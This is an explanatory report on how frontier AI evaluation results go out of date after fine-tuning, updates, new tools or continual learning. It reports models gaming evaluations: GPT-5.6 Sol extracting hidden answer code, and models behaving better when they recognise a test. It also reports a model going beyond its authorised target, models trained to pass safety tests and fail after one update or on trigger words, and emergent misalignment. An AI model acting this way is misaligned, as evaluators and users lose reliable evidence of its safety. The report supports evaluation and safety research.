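# How long frontier AI evaluation results stay valid after a model is fine-tuned or updated

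## What an evaluation result describes, and how it goes out of date

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Before releasing one, a developer runs evaluations, in which software or human examiners give the model tasks and grade what it produces. Government institutes and independent groups also run their own tests. Many of the results appear in a system card, the developer's report on the model's testing, usually published at release, and they inform decisions about who gets access and with what protections. Each test covers one version of the model at one moment. Afterwards, the developer keeps training the model, customers adapt it to their own work, and engineers compress it or connect it to new tools. How long a result stays valid depends on these later changes and on what the result described when it was produced.

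METR (2026), a research non-profit that tests AI systems, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June. It estimated the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which the model succeeds half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had run on the same test software, in one case by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer, and the estimate depends on how the cheating attempts are counted. METR's standard practice is to count them as failures, which gives 11.3 hours. Excluding them gives 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement.

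So "GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours" in a table means little without the grading rule, and the reader needs several other facts as well:

- Which checkpoint. A checkpoint is one saved state of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and it is the thing a test actually runs on. METR had the final checkpoint and also a "railfree" one, presumably with protections removed.
- Which harness, meaning the software around the model during a test or in use: prompts, tools, memory, and limits on time and on tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). METR used a ReAct harness, a simple loop in which the model reasons, acts through a tool and reads what happened.
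- How much elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having an ability, from performance, which is showing it, and elicitation is the work of closing that gap. Testers sometimes leave it open on purpose. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) caps one set of hacking tasks at 2.5 million tokens each to keep results comparable over time, and concedes in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that the cap understates what models can do.
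- Whether safeguards were on. A safeguard is a protection against harmful use or behaviour, such as a trained refusal, a classifier that screens messages or a monitor that watches the model's actions. OpenAI reports that Sol "without production safeguards" went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time in one test, against 0% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. If Astra ran with its safeguards on, that comparison would mean something quite different.
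- Who or what did the grading: a person, a piece of code or another model, and under which rules.
- The date. OpenAI began putting Sol into ChatGPT on 9 July, two weeks after METR's post, and METR's word "final" is what ties its numbers to the product.

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological danger, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers for nearly all of this, including whether any version they tested was identical to the one they deployed. Published results seldom include this much detail. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test.

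### How a model changes after the test

A model's weights may change before its public release. Post-training, the stage after the main training run in which a developer shapes a model into a usable product, can continue after outside testers have started work. AISI tested two checkpoints of one Anthropic model in spring 2026. It reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then received a newer checkpoint with the same name, which succeeded in 6 of 10 and also finished a second simulation that the earlier checkpoint had not. With only ten attempts each, the difference could be luck, but AISI still warned that later iterations of one model can change its estimates of what frontier systems can do.

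Whether readers can tell which version of a released model a result describes depends largely on the model's name. Some names refer to a snapshot, which is a dated, fixed version that a developer offers to users, and others are pointers whose target changes. Anthropic states that from its 4.6 generation onward each model name maps to one snapshot, whose weights and configuration it does not update. For some earlier models it also offered short aliases that resolve to the most recent snapshot. OpenAI's *Changelog* for 24 November 2026 records a new snapshot behind "chat-latest", a name that is supposed to follow whatever ChatGPT currently runs. An undated score for "chat-latest" is almost useless because readers can't tell which snapshot was tested. Sources also label the same model inconsistently. Reuel and colleagues give the example of one model that different sources list as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613"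 and "OpenAI GPT-4", of which only "gpt-4-0613" identifies a version.

A developer can check an update with a regression test, a fixed set of tests that it runs again after each change to see what has got worse. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends that such a set have a pass rate near 100%, so that any drop signals a fault. Because the model already passes nearly every test, the set has almost no room to show improvement and will usually miss a new and dangerous skill.

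Customers as well as developers can change a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. Often the customer trains only an adapter, a small set of added weights, while the original weights stay fixed; the most common method is called LoRA. Either way, the result is a new system that the original tests did not cover. *Deprecation notice*, a 2026 post on OpenAI's developer forum, lists "finetuned versions" of several OpenAI models as separate items due for shutdown, which suggests that they are managed somewhat separately from the original models.

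A model can also change through quantization, which means storing its weights at lower numerical precision so that it costs less to run. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, may have no part in this. The programmer Simon Willison observes that most AI labs leave quantization and format conversion to the community and to outside hosting companies. Hosts can also affect scores for more mundane reasons. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks, got different scores when it sent the same questions to the same open models through different hosts. One host never received the setting for how hard the model should reason, so the model performed alike at all three effort levels.

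Other changes leave the model's weights unchanged. An operator can connect a search engine or rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each conversation. OpenAI's healthcare configurations of November 2026 pair existing models with a harness for clinical questions and a dedicated index of medical sources. A service can also route each request to one of several models, so a user who believes she is talking to the tested model may be talking to a smaller one.

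### Ability, tendency and protection

Some tests measure what a model can do, others what it tends to do, and others how well its safeguards hold. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) defines a capability roughly as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried, and a propensity as a behavioural tendency. For example, a model may be able to explain how to build a bioweapon but refrain from doing so. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among large developers, covers capabilities and leaves the effectiveness of new safeguards to be treated separately. Capabilities and propensities are harder to separate in practice than in definition, as when Sol's tendency to cheat ruined a measurement of its ability.

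A finding that a model can do something tends to stay valid. If a checkpoint has solved a task honestly and more than once, a better harness will not undo that. Further training might remove the ability, so the claim applies to that checkpoint and not to every version with the same name. A finding that a model cannot do something is much more likely to go out of date. It means that nobody got the model to do it with the tools and budget available at the time, and it stops being valid as soon as somebody does. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same Astra model scored 62.7% on a set of puzzle games under one harness and 99.9% under another. The first harness allows a like-for-like comparison between companies' models, while the second shows how far a model gets with the memory features its developer built for it. Both are legitimate things to measure, but a "cannot"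 based on the first result would have been wrong under the second harness.

A model's tendencies can strengthen or weaken unintentionally. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes unsafe propensities as emerging without explicit teaching, so training aimed at something else might create or remove one. METR also believes that the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of a task can influence how often a model cheats. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may change its behaviour too. If a newer version recognises tests more often, it could behave better in them while its behaviour in ordinary use stays the same.

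Safeguard results can go out of date even when the system hasn't changed, because attackers keep learning. A filter that stopped every known trick in March may fail in May against one published in April. The safeguard's location also matters. Trained refusals are part of the model's weights, so fine-tuning can alter them. Fine-tuning doesn't change a classifier that runs outside the model, but anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without the classifier.

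### One invented model over six months

A test result is current to the extent that the conclusion drawn from it still holds for the system now in use. An invented model, Heron, illustrates the four ways results mislead later readers.

On 10 January, Heron's developer tests a checkpoint of the model on 50 hacking tasks, and it solves 20. This is well below the capability threshold of 30 set by the developer's policy. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. Some policies also use thresholds to decide when to test again.

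The developer then trains Heron for three more weeks, mainly to improve how it follows long instructions, and releases the result on 2 February. The system card gives the January score and adds that the later training had no bearing on hacking. This is a carry-over claim, meaning a developer's stated reason why a result from one version also holds for another that nobody tested. McCaslin and colleagues want some estimate of the difference in such cases, but they accept a brief description in words because no established method exists, so Heron's one sentence might well satisfy them. The claim is false. The later training changed the model, and the released checkpoint would have solved 24 tasks.

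In March the developer keeps the weights the same but gives Heron a tool for running code and a memory that lets it work for hours. With these additions, the February checkpoint would solve 29. January's test fairly described Heron without the tool and memory, but Heron now has both.

In April an auditor discovers that the grading code for eight of the tasks rejects correct solutions. Regrading the January attempts raises the score from 20 to 25. The original score was already wrong when the developer recorded it, because the test was faulty, so it did not go out of date. Faults can also make a score too high, as when test questions or answers are in the model's training data (contamination) or the grader misses cheating.

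In May the developer runs the repaired test on Heron as customers use it, with its tools, and it solves 34 tasks, up from 20 in January. Four of the extra tasks came from training, five from the tools and five from the repaired grading. None of the three changes alone would have carried Heron past the threshold of 30. A reader who sees only the two scores will probably overestimate how much the model itself improved.

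In early July an outside laboratory publishes a paper on Heron's willingness to deceive its users. The laboratory ran a sound test in January, and the paper accurately describes the January checkpoint. But other companies have since released two stronger models, so a reader who takes the paper as current evidence of how the best AI systems behave would be mistaken even if Heron had not changed.

These failures need different fixes. If the model has changed, the developer has to rerun the evaluation on the new weights, and if the setting has changed, on the old weights in the new harness. If the grader was faulty, the developer can often regrade stored attempts without a new run, but contamination requires new questions. Readers could interpret the July paper correctly without further testing if it stated the checkpoint and test date near the top.

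## What a test of one version can prove about the next

Heron's developer claimed that three weeks of further training had no bearing on hacking, but nobody had tested the resulting checkpoint. The only test behind the claim was of an older one. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, examines whether that kind of evidence can ever be enough. The paper, which studies a model's behaviour more than its skill, proves that a model that gives no forbidden answers today may still give them after an update, and that no test which only feeds inputs to the model and reads its outputs can rule this out.

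### Aligned now, and aligned after an update

The proof starts from a possibly infinite list of forbidden pairs. Each pair is an input and an output the model should never give in reply, such as a question about bomb-making and working instructions. A model is statically aligned if it produces none of these pairs. This is a weak definition of alignment, since a model that refused every request would meet it.

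A model is robustly aligned for a given set of training data if its alignment survives an update on that data, meaning that it still produces no forbidden pair after one step of gradient descent, whatever the step size. Gradient descent is the ordinary method of training. It uses the loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from those the training data call for, and the gradient, which gives how fast the loss rises as each weight rises. One step moves every weight against its gradient, by an amount that depends on the step size.

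Requiring a result to hold after one step is a weak requirement, because real fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands of steps. It is much more demanding to require that the result hold whatever the step size, since a large enough step can wreck any model. The proof doesn't depend on this second requirement, though, because it works for any step size fixed beforehand.

The theorem holds for any non-empty list of forbidden pairs and any non-empty set of update data, including harmless data unrelated to the list. A model can be statically aligned without being robustly aligned, and no black-box evaluation, which sees only inputs and outputs, can certify robust alignment.

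*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a finite set of tests cannot determine the underlying alignment of a single version of a model if the model adapts to being tested. It borrows from software testing the point that a test establishes nothing about the parts of a program it never ran. The theorem of Bakman and colleagues is stronger in one respect. Even a tester with unlimited queries to the current version can't tell what one update will do.

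### The proof with two weights

The proof relies on the fact that different weights can compute the same function. For example, consider a model with two weights whose output is f = w2·w1·x. Suppose the input x is 1, the loss rises by 1 for each unit the output rises, and the step size is 0.01. Because the weights multiply each other, the gradient for each weight equals the value of the other.

| | Balanced model | Lopsided model |
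|---|---|---|
| Weights (w1, w2) before | (1, 1) | (10, 0.1) |
| Output before | 1 | 1 |
| Gradients for (w1, w2) | (1, 1) | (0.1, 10) |
| Weights after one step | (0.99, 0.99) | (9.999, 0) |
| Output after one step | 0.9801, about 0.98 | 0 |

Before the update, the two models give the same output for every possible input, so no query can tell them apart. After the update, one has barely changed and the other outputs nothing.

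After the step, the output is w1·w2 − 0.01·(w1² + w2²) + 0.0001·w1·w2. If the product of the weights stays at 1, the sum of their squares is at least 2 and has no upper limit. Whoever picks the weights can therefore make the later output any number up to 0.9801. An output of −5, for example, requires a sum of squares of 600.01, which means weights of about 24.5 and 0.04.

With two single weights, the output can only move in the direction that training pushes it. A hidden layer with two or more units removes that limit. Bakman and colleagues take two linear layers at the end of a network, with weight matrices W1 and W2, and replace them with A·W1 and W2·A⁻¹, where A is an invertible matrix. A and its inverse cancel, so every output stays the same, but the gradients change. With a suitable A, one training step on the update data can move the output for a chosen input to any value, even if that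 input is not in the update data. The model must make some error on the update data, since otherwise there is no gradient, and the proof also excludes a few geometrical coincidences.

The written proof uses squared error as the loss, updates only those two layers and replaces the real network with a simple one that approximates it. It also tailors A to the update data and the step size. So the theorem proves that a fragile twin exists for each particular update, which is weaker than proving that a single model fails under every update.

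A second theorem extends the method from one forbidden output to many. The hidden layer only has to be slightly wider than the number of planted outputs, so the amount of bad behaviour that can be concealed in a model may grow in proportion to the model's width.

### Language models built to fail after one step

To see whether real language models can be this fragile, the same team trained two small open ones, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, to behave well but to behave badly after one more training step. The loss had two parts. One pushed the model towards good answers with its current weights. The other calculated the weights that would result from one step on 32 harmless examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and replies, and pushed the model towards bad answers with those weights.

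The team did this for three kinds of behaviour:

- Jailbreak safety. The training data were 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe replies to prompts from a safety dataset, Aegis 2.0. The tests included AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful instructions that the training had not used, with a separate model judging whether each reply was safe.
- Honesty. The model learned to answer trivia questions correctly before the step and to lie after it. The score is its accuracy.
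- Privacy. The model had to withhold facts about fictitious authors, which stand in for private information it was supposed to have forgotten, and then release them. The score is how much of that material comes back.

| Model | Safe replies on AdvBench, before → after | Trivia accuracy, before → after | "Forgotten" facts recovered, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama | 97.5% → 97.3% | 58.8% → 58.2% | 0% → 0% |
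| Fragile Llama | 95.4% → 8.5% | 54.9% → 6.2% | 0% → 100% |
| Ordinary Mistral | 85.2% → 80.9% | 63.5% → 67.2% | 12.5% → 15.0% |
| Fragile Mistral | 94.8% → 4.4% | 61.4% → 12.6% | 0% → 100% |

A tester comparing the models' scores from before the step would have had little reason to distrust the fragile ones. The fragile Mistral even looked safer than the ordinary one. After the step, the fragile models gave unsafe replies to roughly half the questions in two other sets of harmful questions.

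The fault can be triggered by examples other than the 32 used in training. Other Alpaca examples set it off, and so, in most cases, did examples from Dolly, a different instruction dataset. School maths problems from the GSM8K dataset mostly didn't, and after one step on them the fragile Llama still gave safe replies to 92.3% of AdvBench. However, this result depended on the step size. When the team trained and updated with a step ten times larger, the maths problems triggered the fault too, and the fragile Llama's harmfulness score from a second judge rose from 1.0 to 4.9 on a scale of 1 to 5. With a step ten times smaller than the original, the training failed to produce a working fragile model. Longer fine-tuning only partly repaired the damage. After 200 steps on new Alpaca examples, the fragile Llama still gave safe replies to just 32% of AdvBench.

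Bakman and colleagues also report that larger models can hide more, but they varied the size of a LoRA adapter, not the size of the model. They tested how many random sequences one Llama model with 3 billion weights could learn to withhold before an update and reproduce after it. They varied the adapter's rank, which sets how many weights it has, from 2 to 16, and the number of hidden sequences rose roughly in proportion. This agrees with the second theorem as far as trainable weights go, but it gives little reason to think that the largest frontier models hide the most.

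### Impossible to guarantee, which is different from likely to fail

Every fragile model in these experiments had been trained to be fragile, and Bakman and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training ever produces such models. The results for their unmodified models are mildly reassuring. One harmless training step never moved the unmodified Llama's AdvBench score by more than about 1 percentage point, and at the standard step size it lowered the unmodified Mistral's score by at most 7 points. But a single step is a very small update, and experiments with ordinary fine-tuning, which takes many more steps, sometimes find larger losses.

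So the theorem rules out a guarantee but does not establish how likely an update is to cause harm. A developer might still reason that it trained the model itself, that nobody was trying to make it fragile, and that twenty similar updates did no damage. That could be quite a good argument, but its premises come from the model's history and from earlier updates. The clean test of the old version provides only a starting point, and is not enough by itself to show that the result carries over to the new version.

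Somebody who downloads weights from a stranger can't rely on the argument from history, because the stranger may have trained in a fault on purpose. Bakman and colleagues cite similar work by Gloaguen and colleagues, who treat this kind of training as an attack. A publisher could release weights that pass the usual tests, then wait for customers to activate the fault with their own innocent fine-tuning.

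The experiments also don't fully match the theorem, because the fragile language models are not exact twins of the ordinary ones, and testers with a thorough enough set of questions might tell them apart. The team answers that an attacker could add any fixed benchmark to the training data for good behaviour, and the model would then pass it. That works only for benchmarks the attacker can obtain, which seems a decent reason for testers to keep some questions private.

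### Inspecting the weights, or updating a copy

Anyone who could read the weights in the two-weight example would notice the difference between (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes how auditors with access to a model's weights, gradients and internal activity can mount stronger attacks, interpret the model more thoroughly and fine-tune it themselves. Fine-tuning is the most relevant of these to the theorem. A developer that knows exactly which update it plans to make can apply it to a copy and test the copy. The theorem is no obstacle, because the test is run on the updated model.

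Trial updates can expose much that prompting misses. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested 65 versions of one Llama model with 8 billion weights. The versions were made using eight methods meant to remove hazardous biology knowledge, none of which was designed to make a model fragile. The team tried to recover the knowledge with prompts and by tampering with the models' weights or internal activity. On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best of five prompt-based attacks.

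The best-scoring removal method cut the model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 70% to 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The best prompt-based attack raised it only to 28%, so an evaluator who only had prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best tampering attack raised it to 66%. For six of the eight removal methods, a single gradient step on biology papers raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points.

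These updates used text on the subject the model was supposed to have forgotten, so the result is less surprising than a lapse in safety after fine-tuning on general instructions. All the versions also came from one fairly small model. Fine-tuning still outperformed a private set of attacks from AISI on 60 of the 65 versions, which suggests that Che and colleagues hadn't simply compared it with weak prompts.

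A developer can use the same approach to estimate a worst case before release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. OpenAI used tasks related to creating threats, with web browsing, for biology and security puzzles for hacking. The trained model still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself under the company's "High" capability threshold in both fields, and this contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. If a determined effort by the developer didn't get past o3, a customer's routine fine-tuning probably won't either. Somebody with better data or a later training method might, so this conclusion may also go out of date.

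Trial updates can also miss problems, because testers can try only some of the possible updates, just as they can try only some of the possible prompts. An auditor who gave the fragile Llama one trial step on maths problems would have seen 92.3% safe replies and passed it, while one who happened to pick Alpaca would have seen 8.5%. It is sensible to choose trials that resemble the updates people will actually make and to add some hostile ones. Each updated copy then needs enough test questions to detect a change large enough to matter.

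### Which parts of an evaluation survive an update

Much of the work behind an old score may still be useful even when the score no longer applies. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) treats the step from one version to the next as a problem of induction, and begins with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, but every one is also "grue", a made-up property that belongs to things first examined before a certain future date if they are green, and to things first examined later if they are blue. Both descriptions fit the observations, but they imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date. The fragile Llama is close to a real example, because every test of the original version fits both "it refuses harmful requests" and "it refuses them until somebody updates it".

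A projection, as Reynolds uses the term, extends a finding from observed cases to unobserved ones, and it is projectible if the evidence warrants that extension. To check this for each result, he would have evaluators record the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome measured and the period covered. An unchanged product name is not evidence that the object is the same.

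After an update, claims that depend on what changed need to be checked again. If the weights have changed materially, claims about the model's outputs need new evidence. Task definitions, rules for which cases to include, reference answers and scoring procedures can often be reused, as can evidence about unchanged parts of the surrounding workflow. In Heron's case, the tasks and the repaired grading code can be reused, but the number of tasks solved has to be measured again. Reynolds would base the amount of retesting on the stakes, how much the provider discloses about the change and how broad a claim the user wants to make.

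Reynolds gives the example of an invented law firm whose AI system drafts research memos for lawyers to review. In tests on 200 requests about termination clauses, 38 drafts have a substantive defect before review and 1 does afterwards. The upper confidence bound on the rate of remaining defects is 2.35%, under the firm's limit of 3%, so the evidence supports that use. Reynolds marks the same use "unresolved" for a later build of the model, because the firm has no evidence that the new build is worse or that it is as good. If the provider won't let the firm freeze a version or find out what has changed, the firm should authorise less use of the system, and sometimes the use becomes impractical.

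His allowance for unchanged parts of the workflow needs care because how many errors reviewers catch can depend on the kind of errors a system makes, a point made elsewhere in the same paper. Suppose the law firm's new build reduces defective drafts from 38 to 19, but the new defects are all missing precedents, whereas most of the old ones were invented citations. Lawyers who check the citations on the page might miss all 19. Final defects would then rise from 1 to 19, even though the model is better and the lawyers and instructions are the same. Evidence about human review therefore depends partly on the model being reviewed, so a careful firm would collect it again for the new build.

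The comparisons a developer can make after an update also depend on which results it kept. If one task improves by 20 points and another worsens by 20, the average doesn't change. Reynolds cites 32 comparisons in which other researchers added irrelevant text to test questions. The median net change was under 1 percentage point, while scores on individual questions changed by nearly 7 points on average. Those comparisons changed the prompts, not the models, but gains and losses can also cancel out between two versions of a model. A developer that stored only the total scores couldn't detect this.

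### Models that learn while people use them

All of this assumes that models stay fixed between updates. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers models that don't. At present, a developer trains a model, freezes its weights, tests it and releases it. Under continual learning, the weights would keep changing in response to users, so by its sixth month the model would differ from the one that was tested, and there would have been no new release to prompt another test. A chatbot's memory of earlier conversations is different because it gives the model text to read without changing its weights.

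The argument uses an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, which passes its safety tests and then learns from its users. Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it, and it gets better at exploiting them. Developers, most of them with honest reasons, push back when it refuses a request, and it gradually refuses less. It might also learn to behave more cautiously when a conversation looks like a test. None of this requires an attacker. Learning from users changes the same weights that store CodeBot's learned refusals.

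Testing continuously is an obvious response, but the tests themselves could become training data, and the model might learn to pass them without becoming safer. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests several other measures:

- limits on how far a model may drift from its tested state, with an automatic new test beyond them
- detailed logs of what the model has learned
- separating the parts of a model that hold its safety behaviour from the parts that learn
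- continuous monitoring by regulators in place of a single approval.

The first of these is harder than it looks if drift is measured as the distance between weights. If each weight in the two-weight example can move by at most 0.1, the balanced model's output can fall only to 0.81, but the lopsided model's can fall to 0. Limiting changes in behaviour instead would avoid this problem, but enforcing that limit would require rerunning the behavioural tests.

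The same piece also proposes checking whether the internal mechanisms behind refusal remain after each batch of learning. This might reveal weakening refusal before it shows in the model's answers, and would take less work than searching through prompts. Researchers don't yet have mature methods for tracking these mechanisms through training. The piece acknowledges that continual learning had not arrived at scale for frontier models by January 2026, when the piece was published, so testers can still ask for a fixed version and expect to get one.

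## Experiments that fine-tune a model and test it again

Researchers can check directly whether a test result still holds after fine-tuning by testing a fixed version of a model, fine-tuning it and running the same test again. Qi, Zeng and colleagues did this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They collected 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the companies prohibit, and had GPT-4 score every reply for harm from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of replies that scored 5.

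| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples meant to make the model obedient, none openly harmful | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, which the team kept the same before and after fine-tuning. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and training Llama on ten took five gradient steps.

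Most customers don't want to remove a model's refusals, so the last two rows, which cover harmless datasets, are more relevant to them. The team trained on each dataset for a single pass, using the officially recommended settings for Llama. After training on Alpaca, Llama gave about 53 fully harmful replies out of 330, up from about 1. That is far fewer than after a deliberate attack, but the rise of about 16 percentage points is much larger than the change of about 1 point that Bakman and colleagues saw in their unmodified Llama after one step on harmless data. The models and tests differ, though the amount of training probably explains part of the gap.

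Training settings matter as well as the data. Safety generally fell further when Qi and colleagues raised the learning rate (the step size) or used smaller batches. In every fine-tune on harmless data they examined, safety fell more for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other categories, so an old safety result might still hold for one kind of request but not for another.

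Adding examples of refusals to the training data reduced harmful replies but didn't fully restore the model's original safety. With 100 refusals mixed into the 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful replies after training was 23.0% instead of 91.8%. When the model was trained on the Alpaca dataset, adding 500 refusals lowered the rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, and adding 1,000 did no better. A customer could also cheat a repeat test. The team trained a version that gave fully harmful replies to 4.2% of the ordinary test prompts, but to 63.3% once a few trigger words were added. A standard test after fine-tuning is therefore good evidence if the customer is honest, but rather weak evidence otherwise.

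*DataShield* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning data weakens refusals by making the model more willing to answer requests in general, even though it still recognises harmful requests as harmful. If so, a test in which the model labels dangerous requests could give the same result after fine-tuning while its refusals weaken. This mechanism would also explain why screening training data is difficult. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which about 100 benign examples severely degraded safety, and notes that a filter for toxic content would find nothing to remove from such data.

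### Narrow training, broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported an effect they named emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. When asked about subjects unrelated to programming, the model sometimes expressed a willingness to kill people or a desire to take over the world, even though the training data contained nothing of the kind.

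*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) gives the reported rate of misaligned responses as roughly 20% for GPT-4o and about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. These rates depend heavily on the questions asked. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that the 20% comes from eight questions that Betley's team picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

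Betley's team also trained models on secure code, and those did not become misaligned. This control matters because any fine-tuning can shift a model's behaviour a little. Costa and Vicente (*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, 2026) repeated the comparison on GPT-4o and three newer models, using the same recipe for secure and insecure code within each family. They sampled 30 answers to each of the eight questions and had GPT-4o score them from 0 to 100, where higher means better aligned.

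| Model | Before | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 (235 billion weights) | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 (397 billion weights) | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

The secure-code column rules out fine-tuning in general as the cause for the OpenAI models, but only partly for the Qwen models, since Qwen3 lost 11 points after fine-tuning on secure code. A drop in safety can be attributed to a dataset's content only after subtracting this kind of background loss. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), which tries to predict misalignment from training data before training, counts a shift only if it exceeds what neutral question-and-answer data produces on the same model.

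Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) added further controls in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on correct and incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Incorrect advice on any of the subjects made the model broadly misaligned, even under a stricter definition of misalignment that excluded a mere wish for more power, while correct advice did not. A version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests was about as susceptible, so the effect can't simply be the loss of trained refusals. The effect also appeared in o3-mini, a reasoning model, when the team rewarded wrong answers without supplying any misaligned text to copy.

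The largest replication, by Schreiber and Goldstein, had less alarming results. They tested GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters, using 240 prompts and collecting more than a million responses. They counted a model as emergently misaligned only if the version fine-tuned on insecure code did significantly worse than a version fine-tuned on secure code. GPT-4o showed the effect again. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed it in both training runs, and three others showed it in one.

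The two consistent cases both have more than 200 billion weights, and the paper suggests that the effect needs a model of about that size, which would mean small models are mostly safe. That conclusion seems unreliable, because very few of the tested models are that large and GPT-4o's size is an outside estimate. When the same team trained on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 models they tried did significantly worse on the alignment prompts. Some of that decline is direct rather than emergent, since several prompts concern safety and harm, as the bad advice did. But Wang and colleagues also cite work in which a model with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40% of the time.

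A good alignment score before fine-tuning offers little protection against misalignment afterwards. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models whose early training data differed in its content about AI behaviour. Some started with much lower rates of misalignment, but all four became misaligned when fine-tuned on any of three harmful datasets. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the models that started out best aligned tended to lose the most alignment, although they caution that this may reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning.

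Outsiders can't easily check how far these results apply to the newest commercial models. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 is the largest frontier model that OpenAI's public fine-tuning service accepts. The study used the April 2025 version. Nobody outside the company can run the same experiment on GPT-5.6 Sol unless OpenAI arranges it.

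### Predicting which answers will change

If a developer could predict which evaluation results fine-tuning would worsen, it could reuse the others. The two main accounts of emergent misalignment differ on how far such prediction is possible.

The first account is that a model learns many characters from its original training text, including villains, and that training on bad answers in a narrow area strengthens a villain. Wang and colleagues looked for evidence of this with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features people can try to interpret. They found a "toxic persona" feature that responds to the speech of morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned versions behave better. A change in character could affect a model's answers on almost any subject.

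Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the damage is more local. They took 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations and measured how far each lay from the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal activity. They fine-tuned six models on harmful datasets, in 12 combinations. The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more malicious the answer tended to be afterwards. The average rank correlation between distance and maliciousness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. Rewriting a dataset in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut misalignment by 52.5% on average while the content stayed the same.

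The correlation is less useful for single prompts than it looks. Li and colleagues averaged prompts in groups of up to 20, which removes much of the noise, and reported the layer of each model where the relation was strongest. Still, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning helps predict its alignment scores on particular questions afterwards. A tester with limited time might reasonably start with prompts that resemble the new training data, but measuring the resemblance this way requires access to the model's internal activity, which customers of a closed service don't have.

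How the training text is written also matters. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for those that most activate the misaligned features, and found stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on synthetic instructions and replies derived from these documents reliably caused emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on the documents themselves did not. This suggests somewhat less risk for customers who train on human writing than for those who have another model write their examples.

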